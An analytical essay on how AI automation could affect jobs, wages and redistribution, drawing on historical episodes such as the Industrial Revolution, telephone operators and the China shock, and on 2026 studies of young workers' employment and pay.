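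The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about law. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he says powerful robots would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. Anyone who proposed robbing retirees would alarm other groups that might be next, and the retirees' friends and relatives would fight back. His *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she should care mainly about whether the locals respect her property. Hanson's argument holds only if robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and live under the same law as people.

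The usual reply is that pensioners live in societies that still need workers. Their children have jobs, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. The police and officials who would have to carry out an attack on pensioners have parents too. Many pensioners have also paid for at least part of what they receive, which people who had never worked would not have done. Public pensions in Italy cost about 16% of GDP, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that contributions do not cover at least a quarter of this, so they may cover as much as three quarters.

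Governments are also becoming less generous to each pensioner. OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) expects the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 people aged 20 to 64 to rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 in 2050. OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* has spending rising only from 8.8% to 10.0% of GDP over roughly the same period. Spending per older person would then fall by about 28% relative to output per person of working age. (This is a rough figure, because the two averages cover slightly different countries.)

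Part of the fall comes from later retirement. Denmark will raise its pension age to 70 in 2040. But some governments are also making pensions less generous. Slovenia is gradually tying pensions more to prices and less to wages, so its pensioners will keep their purchasing power but fall behind workers.

These changes show that older people's votes do not guarantee them a constant share of income, even as their numbers grow. They are weaker evidence that governments would abandon people after full automation. Governments are cutting back because they have fewer workers to tax for each pensioner, and an economy run by AI would not have that problem.

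Full automation would also put people without jobs in the majority, unlike disabled and destitute people today, so Goldstein and Salib expect strong demand for redistribution. No country has tested this, because all of them still need workers, but oil-rich Norway has come closer than most and remains a democracy.

The example of pensioners shows that a state can support a large group for decades without needing its work, but not what the state would do if it needed nobody's work.

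### If generosity becomes cheap

Some optimists think even a fairly indifferent elite would give people enough. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that people would be fine even if a few oligarchs ended up owning everything. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

Alexander points out in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, 1% of it will equal everything the economy produces today. By his figures, Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He adds that if the owners of only a tenth of all wealth kept a promise like Amodei's, they would give away the necessary 1%.

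Smaller growth would also help a great deal. If output grew tenfold, the cost of what American consumers now buy would fall from about 70% of GDP to about 7%, less than the average OECD country spends on public pensions.

This calculation assumes that everything people buy becomes easier to produce, which may not be true of the land and energy that Barnett worries about. If people are to keep using the same fraction of the world's natural resources, they will need the same fraction of the income those resources earn, however rich the world becomes. Suppose natural resources earn 5% of income today and consumers use four fifths of them, so that resources account for 4 of the 70 percentage points. The cost of keeping everyone at today's level of consumption would then be:

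| Total output | If everything gets cheaper | If resources still earn 5% of income | If resources earn 50% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 7% of GDP | 10.6% | 46.6% |
| 100 times today's | 0.7% of GDP | 4.7% | 40.7% |

Supporting citizens who do not work therefore becomes cheap unless natural resources come to account for most of the world's income, which Trammell and Patel do not expect for a long time. People could also live quite well on less land than they use now. This reasoning seems sound for the first decades, at least if the population does not grow very quickly.

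But a low cost does not guarantee that anyone will pay. Rich countries could already transform the lives of the world's poorest people at little cost to themselves, yet as a group they give well under 1% of their national income in aid. They spend far more on their own pensioners, who, unlike the recipients of aid, can vote in their elections. This suggests that whether people receive support depends more on their political rights than on how much the support costs.

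Alexander accepts part of this in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He says that cheap AI labour removes a major force pushing countries to work for their citizens' good, so he would not be surprised by less redistribution than today, but he thinks a tiny amount might be enough. One of Davidson's commenters doubts that owners would give even that, because they could prefer other uses for their wealth to supporting people, such as running simulations of humanity's finest moments.

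The growth also has to come first. Alexander warns that people in the first industries to be automated, possibly a great many of them, could have a very bad time before the economy has grown a hundredfold.

Even a generous allowance could leave people in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If governments tied the allowance to prices, as Slovenia is starting to do with pensions, and the economy then grew tenfold, people would live as well as they do today, but their share of total income would fall to a tenth of what it is now.

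### Competition for the public's support

Politicians have to compete for votes whether or not the voters work. Reporter.gr reported that before the midterm elections of November 2026, President Donald Trump promised $5,000 cheques to adult American citizens if voters kept the Republicans in control of Congress. The cheques would cost more than $1 trillion. The Democrats campaigned on restoring health spending that the Republicans had cut.

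The Republicans had also reduced the number of people who receive food stamps. Competition between parties protects a group best when it is large enough to swing an election. Food-stamp recipients are a minority, but after full automation people without jobs would be the majority.

Rival owners might seek the public's support too. Suppose two groups of AI owners would each gain 1,000 from controlling the government. If only a fair election can decide between them, each should be willing to offer voters almost 1,000. If they agree to share control, they need not offer voters anything. And if spending 50 on propaganda would win the election as surely, neither will offer voters much more than 50. The cost of propaganda would then limit what voters are offered, the same kind of limit that workers face in Restrepo's model, and AI could lower it by making persuasion cheaper.

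Kulveit thinks persuasion already takes little wealth. He says people in India and Pakistan with little money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in America, and even what Elon Musk believes. That could help the public as well as its opponents. Another commenter suggested that AI would make good content so cheap that pro-human groups could produce content as engaging as anybody else's, even if they funded only 1% of all content. The public would have less chance of persuading anyone if a few companies decided which content people saw.

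Goldstein and Salib doubt that any one group could gain complete control from within a liberal democracy. They note that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, courts and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent it. If one company became too powerful, they say, the government should break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. But the government did not need Standard Oil's help to run its courts or its army. A government that relied on an AI company for both would find that company much harder to break up.

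## What past automation did to workers

Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over most of the work people used to do, yet most adults in rich countries have jobs, and their pay buys far more than their ancestors' did. Many people conclude that technology always creates enough new work. The record largely supports them for whole economies over several decades, but the workers whom machines replaced often did much worse.

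### How automation raises or lowers wages

The textbook model with a constant σ does not let machines take over work that people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, allow for this by dividing production into tasks, some for people and some for machines. When machines take over a task, people have less to do, which lowers labour's share of income and pushes wages down (the displacement effect). But the machines also make production cheaper, so output grows and employers want more people for the tasks that only people do (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear in which people have a comparative advantage, and these always raise the demand for labour and labour's share.

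Suppose baking in the bread economy consists of ten tasks, each of which accounts for a tenth of the income. The 100 workers do seven of the tasks, so they get 700 of the 1,000 loaves. Then machines take over two of those seven tasks.

| | Tasks people do | Output (loaves) | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 of 10 | 1,000 | 7 | 70% |
| Machines slightly better than workers | 5 of 10 | 1,200 | 6 | 50% |
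| Machines much better than workers | 5 of 10 | 1,600 | 8 | 50% |
| The same, with two new tasks for people | 7 of 10 | 1,600 | 11.2 | 70% |

Without new tasks, the wage rises only if output grows by more than 40%. Carvalho notes that Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson call cases like the second row "so-so automation", in which workers lose their tasks and the economy gains little. In the last row, two new tasks for people make two of the machines' tasks unnecessary, and labour's share returns to 70%.

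Nothing in the model guarantees that the new tasks will arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo think new tasks were already arriving more slowly before modern AI. They attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to that slowdown, and partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and slower productivity growth.

### Britain's Industrial Revolution

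In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen explains both periods in the same way. Capital and labour could not easily replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. The new technology needed factories, machines and houses for workers in the growing towns. While these were scarce, most of the gains went to the people who owned them, and the rate of profit doubled. But owners saved about a fifth of their profits, whereas workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits led to more investment. By the middle of the century there was enough capital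 to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. In Allen's simulations the pause disappears if the population does not grow, because there are fewer new workers to equip.

Cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate also helped British workers after 1850, though Allen thinks they mattered less. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on institutions, including workers' ability to bargain collectively and strike.

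Allen's mechanism worked because new machines needed workers. If the mills could have run without workers, the owners could have kept reinvesting their profits without bidding up wages.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes some of Allen's figures. He says Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and that newer data give almost the same result. His larger disagreement is about labour's share of income.

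| | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (1770 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 116 | 144 |
| Real wage (1770 = 100) | 100 | 109 | 112 | 127 |
| Labour share, according to Crafts | 61% | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Labour share, according to Allen | 57% | 56% | 48% | 49% |

Real wages can lag behind output even if labour's share stays the same, because workers don't buy the same things they make. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a day and earns the value of 6. A better loom lets her make 20 yards and earn the value of 12, so her share is still 60%. But if the price of cloth halves relative to bread, her wage buys no more bread than before. British cotton became much cheaper in this period, and some of the benefit went to foreign customers.

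Crafts is probably right about labour's share. Allen's own later estimates, from 2019, put it at 57% in both 1798 and 1846. Capital's share grew, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Even so, real wages rose by only 12% in the 50 years to 1820.

Crafts blames slow wage growth on slow productivity growth. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.4 between 1850 and 1870. The population was also growing fast enough that real wages should have fallen by about a quarter, judging by earlier centuries. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a weaker warning about AI than it first appears. But it is not very reassuring either, because it doesn't show how workers would cope with a technology that spread in a few years.

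Some trades fared far worse than the average. Spinning machines gave hand-loom weavers far more yarn to weave, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. But power looms then mechanised weaving too. By 1830 the hand-loom weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 of them were left. Farm labourers also suffered, and they rioted in the early 1830s as threshing machines took away their winter work.

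A weaver in 1805 could reasonably have concluded that machines were good for weavers, but he would have been wrong. Many workers could make the same mistake about AI if progress towards AGI follows the jagged path Restrepo describes.

### Farms and new job titles

American farming shows that an economy can replace most of its jobs with new ones. According to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1% did two centuries later, when food was far cheaper and more plentiful. New jobs appeared in factories and later in offices, and they paid much better.

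But the change was slow. Agriculture's share of workers fell by an average of about 2.2% of its previous level each year. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire annually, so farming could have shrunk at that rate without any farmer changing jobs, as long as few young people took it up. In practice the decline was uneven, and many people did have to leave farming. Shares of workers and shares of tasks are not quite the same thing, but the decline of farming looks much more like the slow automation in Korinek and Suh's model, under which wages keep growing, than the fast automation that makes them collapse.

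*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looked for new work across the whole American economy. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify people's descriptions of their work, and it adds a title when enough people report a job that doesn't fit the existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. By comparing successive editions, Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs whose titles were added since 1940. The figure is 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

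These numbers are approximate, because the bureau does not record how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 60% of its workers have new jobs. When they checked this against individual records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional. A new title also does not always mean a new activity. Sommeliers existed long before 2010, but there were too few of them to be listed.

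Autor and colleagues also studied which inventions create new work. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. If a patent resembled the tasks that workers perform, they counted it as automation. An automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matches the tasks of mail handlers. If it resembled what an occupation produces, they counted it as augmentation. A method of strengthening fingernails matches the services of nail technicians. (A patent could count as both.)

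Occupations exposed to augmentation gained new titles and more jobs. Automation reduced employment in the occupations exposed to it and did not lead to new titles there. The results were similar when Autor and colleagues used only the changes that followed from breakthrough patents two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes in jobs. They also found signs that automation has reduced employment more since 1980 than before, while augmentation has not increased it more, but they say their measures are too imprecise to settle this.

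New work did appear, but it came from other inventions and from changes in what people wanted to buy. These findings count against the idea that automation itself creates the jobs that replace the ones it destroys. In principle, inventors could produce a great deal of automation and very little augmentation.

Some of the new jobs were worse than the old ones. Between 1940 and 1980, many were middle-wage jobs in factories and offices. Since 1980, most have been in well-paid professions or low-paid services. For people without a college education, the new jobs have mainly been in low-paid personal and health services.

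### What happened to telephone operators

In 1920, connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the main telephone company, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. It focuses on 2,846 cities of at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

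After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50–80%. The job had provided about 2% of this group's employment, and a larger share of teenagers' employment. Yet young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell, though the wage data for the period are limited. They think employers found new uses for young women's labour once more of it was available.

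The women who were already operators did not do as well. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow them from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. The working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), reports that operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later if their city had switched. Those who still worked had often moved to worse jobs. The typical pay in their occupations was 5% lower than before, compared with 8% higher for similar women unaffected by the change.

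This is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of a major occupation within a decade or two, even if many who lose their jobs do not recover. But the loss was only 2% of one group's jobs, and other employers still needed people. Feigenbaum and Gross found that new jobs made up for less of the loss in cities that relied on manufacturing or where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

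### Robots and Chinese imports

Industrial robots are a less encouraging example. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American regions whose industries adopted robots quickly with regions whose industries did not. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The national effect was small because there were few robots, but the losses were concentrated in places with a lot of heavy manufacturing. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research by Anders Humlum which found that older displaced workers suffered most from robots.

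Imports can replace workers much as machines do. A surge of cheap Chinese goods in the early 2000s, which economists call the China shock, devastated many manufacturing towns in the American Midwest and South. It eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, or roughly 1% of the labour force, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*. The surge had levelled off by 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment in the affected areas was still lower in 2019 as a result.

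The recovery may have been slow partly because falling demand also discourages new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese competition, even after allowing for changes in the number of jobs. The places that most needed new work may therefore have been among the least likely to get it.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, compares AI to the China shock. In one scenario he helped to write, AI leaves about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most, though not all, of the people affected will find new work.

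### Why AI could break the pattern

The machines of the Industrial Revolution mainly replaced physical work, so people could move into work that required more thinking. Carvalho describes this as climbing a cognitive ladder, and he worries that AI will leave no higher rungs. AI could also take over many kinds of thinking at once. The power loom could only weave, so a weaver's children could become clerks. If the same AI can do the work of clerks, accountants and programmers, people who lose one of these jobs cannot count on finding work in the others.

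Not all workers have moved up the ladder. Since 1980, many Americans without a college education have moved sideways or down, into personal service jobs that machines could not do. These jobs may remain available for a while, since Moravec's paradox suggests that physical work could take longer to automate than office work. But they already pay little, and many more people would compete for them if office workers needed them too.

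Workers' bargaining power might also not recover as it did before. By 1840 a strike by hand-loom weavers would not have worried many people, but a general strike would have been a serious threat because employers still needed workers. Workers could therefore lose bargaining power in one trade and regain some in another. Machines did not make labour in general unnecessary in any of these episodes, so none of them shows what would happen if AI did.

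Some people still think the pattern will hold. Stratechery points out that nobody could have conceived of many of today's jobs before they existed. Podcasts, for example, did not exist thirty years ago, and some people now make a living from them. Failing to imagine the jobs of the future is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any. Feigenbaum and Gross add that people in the 1920s and 1930s also feared, wrongly, that lost opportunities would never return. Firms can still profit by finding uses for people who are looking for work.

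Technology also plays little part in creating many new jobs. Autor and colleagues' list of new job titles includes tattooer, hypnotherapist and drama therapist, which probably reflect changes in tastes and incomes. If AI makes people much richer, they may want many more such services.

AI adoption could also be slow. Feigenbaum and Gross write in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to automate the narrow task of switching calls, because operators were involved in nearly everything else the company did. Firms may have similar trouble fitting AI into their work, which would give people more time to adjust.

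These are good reasons to expect new tasks and perhaps a gradual transition, but they do not show that people will do the new tasks. Historically, new jobs went to people almost by default, because usually nobody had invented a machine to do them. If an AI could learn a new job as quickly as a person, it could compete for that job from the start. The employment of horses also grew for a long time, until engines could do nearly all their work.

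Whether AI makes human labour obsolete may depend on how long it takes AI to learn new jobs. If it took 20 years to master a new occupation, a person could train for it and work in it for half a career, but if it took two, many people would still be in training when the job disappeared.

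## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most studies of AI and work compare the labour market before and after that date. By late 2026, American data showed no general loss of jobs. Employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, though economists disagreed about how much of the decline was due to AI. The evidence on pay was weaker, and the two main estimates pointed in opposite directions.

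### How economists measure exposure to AI

Employers do not report which jobs they have given to AI, so economists compare occupations. They score each occupation for "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI could do or already does. Then they check whether workers in high-scoring occupations have fared worse. Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that covers about 830 occupations and typically lists 20 to 30 tasks for each.

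Some scores measure what AI could do. For one of the best known, Tyna Eloundou and her co-authors had the language model GPT-4 rate each task. Other scores track how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts the tasks that appear in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and separates people who hand a task over to Claude from those who do it with Claude's help.

The two approaches can produce very different scores. Suppose a bookkeeper has four equally important tasks. AI could speed up three, but only one appears in the conversations. Her job scores 0.75 for what AI could do and 0.25 for what it is used for. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports an average of 0.33 on Eloundou's measure and 0.17 on Anthropic's, with a correlation of only 0.65 between them.

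A high exposure score does not show whether AI will replace a bookkeeper or help her take on more clients. Comparisons between occupations also miss any effect that all occupations share. If AI cut hiring by 5% in every occupation, the exposed ones would look no worse than the rest.

Comparing employment in jobs exposed to AI with employment in other jobs can also exaggerate job losses. If 100 young people work in each group and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs, exposed employment ends up 18% lower than other employment (90 against 110), although everybody still has a job.

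### The 19% gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. Their sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by Eloundou's measure and divide them into five groups.

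Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

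Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. That decline happened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid off more. Fewer young people left or lost exposed jobs than before.

The decline occurred mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, more easily than knowledge from experience.

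The main weakness of the study is that the gap shrinks a great deal once the comparison allows for education. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed:

| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9% |
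| All three | −8% |

The last estimate is not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 3%, so the true effect could be large or zero.

Graduates hold many of the exposed jobs, and they may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also particularly good at the work graduates do, so controlling for education may hide part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence that AI, or something else specific to exposed work, plays a part.

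The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

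### Why the national figures look normal

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that follows the whole American labour market, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in its analysis of 14 October. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* describes an earlier edition, which found that the mix of occupations was changing at about the same pace as it did after computers and the internet arrived in offices.

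The Yale and ADP results can both be right. Fewer than 10% of the workers in the ADP sample are aged 22 to 25, and 57% of those were in the two most exposed groups of jobs. When their employment in those jobs fell by 11%, the loss was at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A change that small is easy to miss in national figures. The Yale analysis is therefore good evidence against mass job losses but weak evidence about people starting their careers.

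In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that supplies the official unemployment rate. They find that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

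This is reassuring about unemployment, but less so about careers. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. If many graduates took jobs like this, the ADP gap would grow while unemployment stayed the same. The survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

Job advertisements might show changes in hiring sooner, but two studies of them disagree. Economists at the New York Fed compared American job postings by occupations' exposure to AI in Liberty Street Economics and found little sign of a distinct fall caused by AI. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that postings fell further in the most exposed occupations, mostly for junior jobs. The fall occurred whether or not the firms had started using AI tools, and Revelio Labs concludes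 that firms are holding back on hiring in anticipation of AI. That is possible, but postings could also fall at firms that do not use AI if something else were responsible.

### Interest rates and the pandemic

The most likely alternative explanations are higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising interest rates in 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. A software company with too many staff and more expensive loans would have hired fewer junior programmers even without AI. But programming scores very high for exposure to AI, so in a simple comparison of occupations the whole decline would look like an effect of AI.

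*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts American white-collar employment at 31.9 million, about 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend. The report was published in November by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to slow hiring, not layoffs.

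The report compares white-collar employment with a trend line, but employment might have fallen below that line without AI. The comparison also starts in April 2023, when unemployment was at its post-pandemic low of 3.4%, which makes the shortfall look larger. The researchers warn that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of it.

The ADP study better addresses whether interest rates and pandemic hiring explain the decline. The gap among young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, exposed jobs were already roughly back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, so the later decline is more than the end of a temporary boom. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. These two factors probably explain some of the fall in junior hiring, but they seem unlikely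 to explain all of it.

Hiring has been slow across the economy, which is hardest on people who do not yet have a job. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the United States created almost no net jobs over 2025. Unemployment could still stay low because the labour force also barely grew.

The labour market may have begun to recover, which would help to separate the explanations. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026) reports fewer than 200,000 new claims for unemployment insurance in each of two successive weeks. Job postings on Indeed had also stopped falling year on year, after almost four years of decline. If hiring recovers everywhere except in junior jobs highly exposed to AI, AI will become a much more convincing explanation.

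Employers' statements are not very informative. According to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in Business Today's *US jobs paradox*, American employers blamed AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026. That was 22% of all announced cuts, and more than twice the number blamed on AI in all of 2025. But a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said some do.

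A New York Fed survey conducted in August 2026 suggests that layoffs due to AI are rare. As Slok reports in *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026), 34% of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4% reported layoffs. Among manufacturers using it, 22% were retraining staff and none reported layoffs.

### Why firms can produce more without changing their workforce

AI can make individual workers much faster without making the firm much more productive. Suppose a software company's programmers spend half their time writing code and the other half on meetings, testing and repairs. If AI doubles the speed at which they write code, each project takes 75% as long, so the team can complete only a third more projects in the same time.

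What happens to employment then depends on how much more software customers want, perhaps because it has become cheaper:

| Increase in projects that customers want | Programmers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 8 |
| 33% | 10 |
| 60% | 12 |

A company with ten programmers that needs only eight may not lay anyone off. If one programmer leaves each year, it can reach eight in two years by hiring nobody. Layoffs stay low and experienced staff keep their jobs, but new graduates cannot get hired, which is much like the pattern in the ADP data.

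In France's software and IT industry, employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025 while output continued to grow, according to figures from INSEE, the national statistics office, cited by Clubic. AI may have contributed to the fall, but the figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

In the United States, software developers' share of employment rose over the year to October 2026, according to Berger's *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026). Demand for software may have grown enough to keep them busy. But official statistics count "computer programmers" as a separate and much smaller occupation, and Edlich and Slok show that employment in it fell by 17% between 2022 and 2024.

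Many firms have also gained little from AI so far. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that AI could automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He thinks many employees use it as a better search engine because nobody has trained them to do more. He expects this to change as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive.

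### Two estimates of what happened to pay

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, combine Anthropic's usage scores with official data on pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They count an occupation as highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half its tasks, weighted by importance. They estimate that real wages in these occupations grew 6.7% less than in other occupations after ChatGPT's release. They find no significant effect on employment and conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

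If this were right, it would be an early case of real wages suffering while employment did not fall. But only 11 occupations meet the threshold, and the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The effect is 1.9% with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and with 0.6 it is 1.7% and not statistically significant.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Seven of the 11 occupations score above 0.6. If those seven fell behind by only 1.7%, the other four (statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects) must have fallen behind by about 15% for the average to be 6.7%, which seems unlikely.

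The main estimate may use the exposure score itself instead of the threshold. Edlich and Slok also report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, which they could not have calculated with the threshold because no blue-collar job meets it. If the main estimate does use the score, 6.7% would be the difference between a job in which nobody uses AI and one in which people use it for everything, and the difference for the 11 occupations would be only about 3%.

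The paper's appendix gives another reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, real wages rose by 2–3% in four of the five most exposed occupations, compared with an average of 0.4% across all 321 occupations. In the fifth, computer programming, they fell by 6%.

The job website Indeed found the opposite in advertised pay. Business Today describes a chart in which pay in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 46% between 2021 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 25% in the least exposed. Much of the difference came from changes in which jobs employers advertised. After adjusting for the mix of occupations, Indeed put the advantage of exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release at 5.7%. It was 4.7% within the same job titles and 2.4% after also adjusting for seniority.

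Seniority matters because average advertised pay can rise when employers advertise fewer junior jobs. Suppose a company advertises ten junior jobs at $50,000 and ten senior jobs at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If it withdraws five of the junior advertisements, the average rises by 11%, to about $83,000, even though neither kind of job pays more. Young people who saw only the 11% rise might not realise that there were fewer jobs for them.

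Indeed's figures also cover only new advertisements, while Edlich and Slok use the pay of everyone in the job, and the two define exposure differently. Esther Smith (2026) contrasts the Apollo result with an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that employers pay 62% more for roles that ask for AI skills by name. That premium shows how much employers value a scarce skill, but not what AI does to the pay of people who lack it.

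Base pay has changed little in the ADP data, though these data leave out bonuses and shares. On this evidence, AI has probably not raised or lowered the typical exposed worker's pay by much. Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, which may be easier than cutting current employees' pay.

### Four scenarios for the next 30 years

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four possible futures for the United States. They start from official projections that total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) will grow by 1.1% a year in most of the private sector, then add growth from AI.

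| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income without AI |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners in the richest fifth |
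| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

In the third scenario, the unemployment rate is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, and the share of adults in the labour force is one point lower. In the fourth, unemployment is two points higher and the share in the labour force is four points lower. Dynan and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. They stress that faster change would mean more layoffs.

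The fourth scenario is still mild compared with Restrepo's model, since 94% of the workers keep their jobs, but workers' share of income could still fall a long way. In the first scenario, GDP ends up 16% higher after 30 years. Suppose twice the productivity boost made GDP a third higher, and workers' total income stayed where it would have been without AI. A labour share of 60% would then fall to 45%, so anyone who looked only at employment would greatly underestimate the change.

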